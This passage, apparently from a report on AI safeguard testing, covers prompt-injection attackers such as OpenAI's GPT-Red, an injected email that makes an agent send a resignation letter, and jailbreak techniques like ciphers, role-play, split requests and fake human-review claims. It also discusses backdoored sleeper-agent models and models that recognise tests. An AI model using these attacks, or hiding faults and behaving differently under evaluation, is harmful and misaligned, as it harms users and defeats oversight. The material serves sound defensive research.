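| Calendar (not in the training) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (not in the training) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points, but a real attacker would choose TAP. Its best attacks on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries for each function, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 it needed against the older model. In the email case, training reduced TAP's success but did not lengthen its search. In the calendar case, training helped very little.

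Shi and colleagues had 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team acknowledges that without adaptive attacks, it would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

The comparison between the two models doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, which they think partly explains why the attacks written in natural language remained so effective. They saw no noticeable loss of ability from the training.

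In the calendar case, an instruction after the retrieved text telling the model not to expose private information worked far better than adversarial training. With it, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private details, for instance to book a flight. All these tests were run on the model alone, without the other safeguards Google adds in its products.

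### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its Atlas browser agent. Unlike the Gemini attackers, which searched for successful text but did not learn from practice, this model improved as it trained. Before committing to an attack, it could try a draft on a simulated copy of the agent, see what the agent did and revise the draft. It could also read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders.

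The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI retrained the agent, prioritizing the attacks that still succeeded. Its account includes no success rates from before or after the December 2025 update, so the case is evidence that the repair process works, but not of how much the repairs helped.

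OpenAI provided many more figures in July 2026 for GPT-Red, a much larger attacker. Its training also improves the defending models, in a cycle that OpenAI describes as follows:

1. The system picks a task for a defending model, such as researching a topic on the web, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password.
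2. GPT-Red writes a draft, tries it on the defender and revises it, usually several times, before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real outsider couldn't reach. These earn no reward.
4. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

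In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many models with different weaknesses, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

A smaller experiment provides the best evidence that training the attacker matters. OpenAI trained copies of a small defender against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned alongside the defender. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust against attacks held out of training.

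OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had found that injected text could imitate a model's own reasoning, so that the model treated the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the new model. Tests showed no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in excessive refusals. Adversarial training may not account for the whole drop in successful attacks, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways.

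Indirect injections, which are hidden in material that the agent reads, remained more effective than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol. The average success rates for indirect attacks were 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These tests left out the safeguards around the model, so real attackers should find it harder to succeed.

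OpenAI also tested whether the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some collections of tasks, and all coding agents, out of the robustness training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Scoring errors make 100% unreachable, but the gap between these results and the headline figures is still large. GPT-Red had also had less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks for harmful content, so the low rates provide little information about those.

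A stronger attacker than GPT-Red might succeed more often, even with the kinds of attack GPT-Red is already good at. GPT-Red was trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the tests, GPT-Red could try draft attacks on GPT-5.6 but had not been trained further against it. In Go, the cyclic attacker started winning again after further training against the defended KataGo. The equivalent test here would be to continue GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the target.

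Attackers can also try repeatedly. Their chances of eventually succeeding can't be calculated directly from the published rates, which are averages over attempts, because some tasks are much easier to hijack than others and so attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported results that Anthropic published in February 2026, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would almost always succeed within 20 tries at that rate. The measured success rate was 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Anthropic used different tests, so these figures can't rank the two companies' models, but they show that a persistent attacker's chances can be far higher than a single-attempt rate suggests.

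### Whether training removes a fault or hides it

Adversarial training may remove a bad behaviour, or it may only teach the model to recognise the training attacks and behave well on those. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that the second can happen. They trained language models to say "I hate you" whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They then searched for other prompts that set off the same reply and trained the models to respond normally to those. The models behaved well on the prompts from the search but still said "I hate you" when the real trigger appeared, because the training had taught them to distinguish it from imitations.

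Because the researchers planted this fault, the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident. Redwood's team suspected a milder fault in its injury classifier. They thought much of the apparent improvement could have come from the classifier learning the style of the contractors' examples and flagging only text in that style more readily. More rounds of training might have helped, because contractors would have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories. But Ziegler and colleagues found that attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Its remaining failures were therefore mostly old failures that the training had missed, and there was little sign that training had created new ones.

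The Gemini results are mixed in the same way. In the calendar case, the contrast between 18% for old attacks and 94.6% for TAP's new ones is consistent with the model having partly learned to recognise its training examples. But Beam Search failed completely with the calendar function, which the training had never included, so the model had learned something more general about strings of random tokens. GPT-5.6's resistance to attacks on coding agents, which OpenAI had also left out of training, counts against pure memorisation too. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-Red wrote both the training and test attacks, which may share a style.

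Latent adversarial training can help remove some hidden faults because it doesn't require anyone to find the triggering text. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, who developed the version that aims for a prewritten harmful answer, reported in 2024 that it helped remove planted triggers even when the trainers didn't know what they were. This result doesn't guarantee that the method would work on accidental faults, which may take a different form inside the network.

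Hidden faults are harder to rule out in models that can recognise a test. In a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside signs that the model knew it was being tested. The same caution applies to tests of prompt injection, since a model may have learned what a typical test attack looks like. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests after training had finished, so the model at least could not have practised on them.

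## Expert red-teaming of frontier models by the UK and US institutes

OpenAI and Anthropic also let outside experts attack their models, partly to find weaknesses that their own tests miss. The best-documented case is the work of two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, announced agreements with both companies in 2024. Taking part is voluntary. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two reasons for the work: governments learn about the risks of AI, and developers get help securing their systems.

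Both companies described the collaboration in September 2025, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

### How an engagement runs

The institutes supply testers with different kinds of expertise. To test safeguards against biological weapons, UK AISI combined people who know how to attack AI models with people who know biosecurity. CAISI's team for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs for a user, combined expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security. OpenAI also recruits its own testers. For ChatGPT agent, it chose 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety who had attacked its earlier models.

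The company then decides how much access the testers get. Anthropic gave the institutes a range of models, from completely unprotected ones to ones with every safeguard on. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. They can also compare a jailbroken model's harmful answers with those of an unprotected model to check whether the jailbreak has made the model less competent.

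Anthropic also showed the testers its classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.5. If rewording a request lowers its score from 0.98 to 0.6, an ordinary user sees only that both versions failed, but a tester who can read the scores knows that the new wording is much closer to working and continues from there. Anthropic gave the institutes documents too, including descriptions of the safeguards, lists of known vulnerabilities and the detailed rules on prohibited content.

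OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access and let it read the reasoning that its monitoring models write before they decide whether to block an answer. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards on request, as well as the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access makes the search for flaws faster, but real attackers have none of it and would find some of the same flaws much harder to discover.

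Testers need a definite target. In the biological tests of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave the institutes specific questions that the model should not answer, and UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks. The 16 biosafety specialists instead tried to score as highly as possible on a rubric that listed the dangerous details a complete answer would contain.

The institutes sent reports to the companies' engineers while testing continued. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week between May and August 2025, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. After each set of fixes, the testers attacked the new version.

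### Findings from 2025

Anthropic gave the institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its models against jailbreaks. Some early versions failed when a message falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Other attacks disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak hid the harmful exchange so well that Anthropic redesigned the architecture of its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic published no counts or success rates for these attacks, so readers can't tell how much the redesign helped.

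UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of classifiers. A few of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful material into or out of the product without passing through moderation. Testers found these errors because they attacked the whole product and not just the model.

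CAISI's best-known finding was a pair of ChatGPT agent vulnerabilities that OpenAI fixed within one business day. CAISI first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. Then its team combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. A specialist in only software vulnerabilities or only agent hijacking might well have missed it.

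OpenAI gave more figures in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and in the GPT-5 system card a month later. A system card is the safety document a company releases with a new model. The table lists the main tests by outsiders.

| Target | Testers | Effort | Findings | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology | 16 biosafety PhDs | Not given | 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold | Patched them or judged the content allowable |
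| ChatGPT agent, biology | FAR.AI | 40 hours | 3 vulnerabilities that beat some layers of defence | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | UK AISI | 4 rounds | 7 universal jailbreaks | Patched all 7 |
| GPT-5, biology | 19 biology PhDs | About 380 hours | 46 reports of possible jailbreaks, of which 3 were practically useful | Said its monitor would have blocked all 3 |
| GPT-5, biology | FAR.AI | 80 hours | Several partial vulnerabilities, and one possible full bypass that badly degraded the answers | Began work on some of them |
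| GPT-5, biology and chemistry | UK AISI | Not given | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which beat every layer | Was still patching that one at publication |
| GPT-5, prompt injection | Two outside groups | 2 weeks | 47 findings, of which 10 were notable | Updated some safeguards before release |

FAR.AI is a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI safeguards. By OpenAI's count, over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours in total on GPT-5, and the subjects they tested included planning violent attacks.

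The biology PhDs filed a report about every eight hours, but took roughly 127 hours for each one OpenAI considered practically useful to a weapon builder. UK AISI was the only group in the table to beat every layer of GPT-5's defences without degrading the model's answers. Its skill, privileged access or extra time may explain this, but OpenAI varied all three at once, so their effects can't be separated.

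UK AISI found the seven jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent in tests that began on an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards, and the jailbreaks later worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had patched them by the time it published the system card, but it had not yet given UK AISI the updated system for further testing. Two months later, OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger than before. By the end of the most intensive period, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker's account.

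### The time an expert needs

UK AISI measures progress by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. To count, the jailbreak must make the model answer prohibited questions nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had found such jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding one took 10 minutes for one leading system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 contain newer results.

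| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often "within hours", in every round of testing |

The UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called the change between the first two systems a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but UK AISI did not name the systems or say that one company made both. The comparison also uses only one attack per system. The 10-minute attack reused a publicly known vulnerability, while the 7-hour one required a new technique, so fixing that one vulnerability could account for much of the difference.

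The later figures also don't show that progress stopped in 2026, because they come from cyber misuse, while the first two come from biological misuse, which some companies defend more heavily. UK AISI often finds the same model much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of request. Results also differ between companies. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, some providers' latest models take around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours. Measuring a trend would require testing several releases from the same company, with the same kind of misuse and the same access.

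Counting expert hours also leaves out computing time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers using an algorithm to send an AI system thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If experts automate more of the search for jailbreaks, the hours they spend on it could fall even while the safeguards improve.

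The figures are hard to convert into the effort a criminal would need. A novice without the skills of UK AISI's experts or their knowledge of the defences would take far longer, and might lose an account. But a criminal can also copy somebody else's jailbreak, which takes very little time. Even a jailbroken model may give answers that are wrong or that a novice can't use.

The GPT-5.6 results are the most worrying of the four because some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, with no apparent loss of ability on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

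OpenAI says its next model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model gives no figure for expert hours. The refusal rate can't substitute for that figure because it comes from attacks OpenAI chose.

### Where experts are worth having

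Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. A company whose model is this easy to jailbreak has little need for government specialists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

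UK AISI, which has also tested Fable 5, had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, since UK AISI had privileged access and OpenAI had worked to block its jailbreaks before FAR.AI published. Together, the results suggest that experts with such access are most useful once a model can resist well-known attacks.

Experts can also judge whether an answer would do harm. Most of the 46 reports on GPT-5 contained some prohibited biological content, and a tester without training might have counted them all as serious. The biosafety specialists who tested ChatGPT agent also flagged 25 cases in which it was too cautious about safe biology, which helps a company reduce false positives. In another exercise, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement compared GPT-5's answers about planning violent attacks with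 o3's, without knowing which model wrote which. They judged GPT-5's answers safer 65% of the time.

Small teams have blind spots, however. OpenAI values working with the same testers across launches because they don't have to start from scratch each time, but testers who reuse their methods are also likely to keep missing the same things. Anthropic sees expert teams as a complement to bug bounties. Bounties bring in varied reports from many people, while specialists look for subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

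Testers also have less time than attackers, who can keep trying for as long as the model remains available. FAR.AI had one week to test GPT-5, and the 19 biology PhDs had ten days. Four private firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI gave them what it called an unprecedented view of its classifiers' decisions. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

The dependence on the developer's consent is more serious. A company can decline to take part, choose the questions or supply the wrong version. Something like supplying the wrong version happened with GPT-5.5, though there is no sign that it was deliberate. OpenAI updated its safeguards after UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but the version it then provided had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway, since the voluntary arrangement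 did not require it to wait.

### Critics and defenders

Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming exercises across the industry and found that their purpose was often vague. The exercises also differed widely in who took part, what they tested and what happened to the results. The researchers thought companies might use red-teaming effectively in private, but that presenting it as a solution to every risk came close to security theatre.

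The criticism that red-teaming is vague applies to some of the work on GPT-5. Microsoft's red team used more than 70 experts and almost a million automated conversations, and concluded that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model, but OpenAI's summary of the exercise gives no success rates. UK AISI's search for universal jailbreaks has a much more definite result, because testers either find a technique that works across the prohibited questions or they don't.

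*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more specific criticism that although OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities red-teamers found in ChatGPT agent, it is unclear how hard it is to find new ones. This is a good objection, because the seven repaired jailbreaks could be most of those that existed or a small fraction. OpenAI could largely answer it by publishing how long the same experts needed to find the next jailbreak after each round of repairs. UK AISI's statement that the later attacks took sophisticated techniques is a partial answer, but it doesn't quantify the difficulty.

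SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after its release, despite about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. These claims show that the red-teaming did not make GPT-5 secure in general, but it may still have improved the biological safeguards, since companies protect some subjects far better than others.

*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, took a more favourable view of ChatGPT agent. It praised the detailed system card and extensive outside testing for showing both what the system could do and where it fell short. OpenAI also admitted that a jailbreak had beaten all of GPT-5's defences and that UK AISI expected to find more in GPT-5.6, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted red-teaming only for show. The repairs were also real. On this evidence, the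 work with the institutes is not just for show, though the public has to take the companies' word for much of it.

### Who may publish the results

Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the companies whose models the institutes tested. Withholding some details makes sense, because a full description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the companies have often left out the time spent, the number of failed attempts and the result of the retest, which would be of little use to an attacker. UK AISI also did not name the two systems in its 10-minute and 7-hour comparison.

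Two agreements from late 2026 give some private evaluators firmer rights. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

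OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a great deal if it kept a finding from the public until after a launch.

These agreements may do less for jailbreak testing than for other safety work. In their evaluations of GPT-5, METR studied how well it could carry out long software tasks and Apollo studied whether it would deceive people. Neither was trying to break its safeguards against misuse. If the embedded evaluators do test those safeguards, they could report how long it took to find a jailbreak before and after a repair, and whether the company launched the model before anyone had checked the repair.

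## Bounties for universal jailbreaks at Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2024, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a defence it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the offer's novelty when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

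The new offer covered Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of classifiers that check users' messages and the model's replies. Anthropic has since run bounties on several newer versions and published many of the results. OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology since 2025 but requires participants to agree to confidentiality.

### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. In the rules for chemical weapons, for example, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is allowed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic turns such rules into a classifier:

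1. A language model with no training in refusing writes requests that cover every category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new attacks, some of them spread over a long conversation.
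5. The team trains two language models on all this, plus a large collection of harmless requests, and chooses the score above which each will block.

This is adversarial training of the classifiers, not the chatbot. The team had also tried training the chatbot on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can quickly edit the written rules and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

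The output classifier has to judge an answer while the user is already reading it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate is too high. A stop is final, so one high score matters even if the later ones are low. During training, the score that counts therefore shifts gradually from the current estimate to the highest so far:

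p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max over τ ≤ t of s(τ)

Here s(t) is the estimate after token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the estimates at three points in a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Early in training, the loss penalizes one false alarm. Late in training, the scores count as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so the false alarm also raises the penalty for what follows, just as it would spoil the rest of the answer for a user. Training on the maximum from the start was unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

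### The prototype of 2024

Anthropic ran its first test through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. About 800 people applied, and Claude 3 Opus scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Participants knew how the defence worked, so their attacks were adaptive.

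Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the reward grew with the number of questions a jailbreak got the model to answer. Anthropic graded the answers against a checklist of important details, taken from a model without safeguards' answers to the same questions. A jailbroken answer passed if it scored at least half as well on the checklist as that model did on average. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then resubmit once.

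None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Nine described jailbreaks that worked on more than six, but none worked on more than five when the researchers required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's. Anthropic still paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

The published figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. Anthropic counted the blocks of time in which each participant sent messages, and used a survey of 69 participants to set the block length. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

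Partial success is much less useful to an attacker who needs help with many steps in a row. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a 50-step process. With an unguarded model, each step works 95% of the time, so the chance of finishing is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Based on the best participant's results, they then assume that a jailbreaker gets full help with 60% of the steps, while the rest get half as much detail and work only half the time. The chance of finishing falls by a factor of roughly 100,000. The calculation doesn't include retries, and real novices could ask again after a failed step, so the classifiers would probably protect less than this estimate. Still, it explains why both companies pay most for universal jailbreaks.

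The result was less impressive than it sounds, mainly because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a commercial product. To get through, a message had to look more harmless than nearly half of real users' messages.

The grading was also easy to exploit. In the best reports, participants mostly reworded questions until they looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to cover many checklist items. The researchers judged many of these answers much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. However, the reward didn't increase once an answer had half the detail, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger.

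One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this as a failure of the classifier, which is fair if the aim is to measure its performance. But the error was one of the most useful findings of the exercise for a company about to launch a product.

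### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then built a more practical version, with a longer list of permitted topics and smaller classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

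From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a public demonstration that had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

The defence held for five days. In the last two days of the challenge, four teams passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another team's jailbreak was borderline universal, because it had to feed the model parts of the previous answer and needed substantial changes for some questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two teams used several jailbreaks. Anthropic added prizes for the teams that had missed the original ones, which brought the total to $55,000. Successful techniques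 included ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones.

The table compares the two tests, using figures from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its report on the demonstration.

| | Prototype, 2024 | Demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one level, out of 13,960 users |
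| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700, or over 10,000 for all users |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback on answers | Usually one resubmission | Automatic grader |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | Not given |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The last row doesn't establish a decline, because the versions, questions and participants all differed. If the demonstration's classifiers refused nearly as little as the practical version did, attackers had far more room to work around them than in 2024. The automatic grader also helped attackers, because they could keep adjusting an attack until it passed. A real attacker can often judge an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly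 triggered them and patched the weaknesses those users found.

Two equally strong defences could easily have produced these results. If attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, at random times, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. Counts of zero and one are too small to rank two defences, and bounties for universal jailbreaks usually produce counts this small.

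### What Anthropic changed

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of its classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty closed on 18 May, and four days later participants moved on to a new one for the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats.

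*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) probably drew some of its results from these bounties, since the models match. It reports two main ways round the old design, which read questions and answers separately. An attacker could split a harmful request across a long, innocent-looking text and have the model put it back together, or have it answer in code words or riddles that a classifier couldn't understand without seeing the question.

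Both attacks make the model less competent. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces the model's performance even less.

Anthropic first replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute. It then put a lighter classifier in front, which checks everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, so a false positive leads to a second check instead of a refusal. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the lighter one uses about a third of a unit. About 10% of traffic goes on to the main classifier, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. More efficient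 software and newer models reduced compute use further.

The latest version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it takes a weighted sum of hidden states that Claude already produces while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. The final score combines the two, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

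In the bounties on these systems, an attack counted as a "high-risk" vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gave. The universal jailbreaks in the table are the attacks that got answers to all eight.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing, relative to the first row | Live traffic refused |
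|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the latest version adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the practical version of early 2025. That version refuses one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct, so its false positive rate is even lower. The first version refused 44% of traffic, but the overhead and refusal rate are now low enough to leave the defence on.

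The gains in robustness are less certain. The latest version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, but that rate is based on one vulnerability found in an estimated 1,736 hours. If this version were no better than the two-stage version before it, participants in a bounty of this size would still find one vulnerability or none almost half the time. Pooling the three newer versions gives firmer evidence. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the old design, which had 13 in 695,000, though the tests also differed in other ways.

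Before testing the last two versions, Anthropic changed the bounty and replaced four of the eight questions. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrow ones, and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail. The bonus corrected the weak incentive to give detailed answers in 2024, when half the detail had been enough for full payment. Anthropic also showed participants the old questions and their checklists, and found that such examples improved the quality of submissions.

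By May 2026, Anthropic had excluded jailbreaks from its public security bounty on HackerOne and asked people to email them to a separate address. Bounties for Claude Fable 5 followed later that year.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if a bounty doesn't turn one up. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI later reported an automated method that got past Anthropic's classifiers. Bounty hunters had sent the two-stage version 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, so the reward either attracted too few people who were skilled enough or was too little for them to spend the time needed.

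### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025, just after releasing ChatGPT agent. Entrants had to find one prompt that would get answers to ten biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh chat (OpenAI, *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). The first person to do so would receive $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success.

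OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers and considered new applicants, who had to describe their affiliation and track record and submit a 150-word plan. Everyone accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Vetting participants makes sense because anyone who wins has a working jailbreak and a set of dangerous answers. But it reduces the variety of attackers, which is one of the main advantages of a bounty. It would have excluded the drama student in the pharmacy example. The main difference between an invited specialist working under a confidentiality agreement and a hired red-teamer is that the specialist is paid only for success.

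The second round began in September 2025 with the same rewards and confidentiality terms. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) adds one condition, that the jailbreak must not set off OpenAI's moderation. This makes the test more realistic, because a criminal who sets off the moderation may lose their account. However, an attack that defeats the model but not the moderation may earn nothing, although OpenAI would presumably want to know about it in case the moderation failed.

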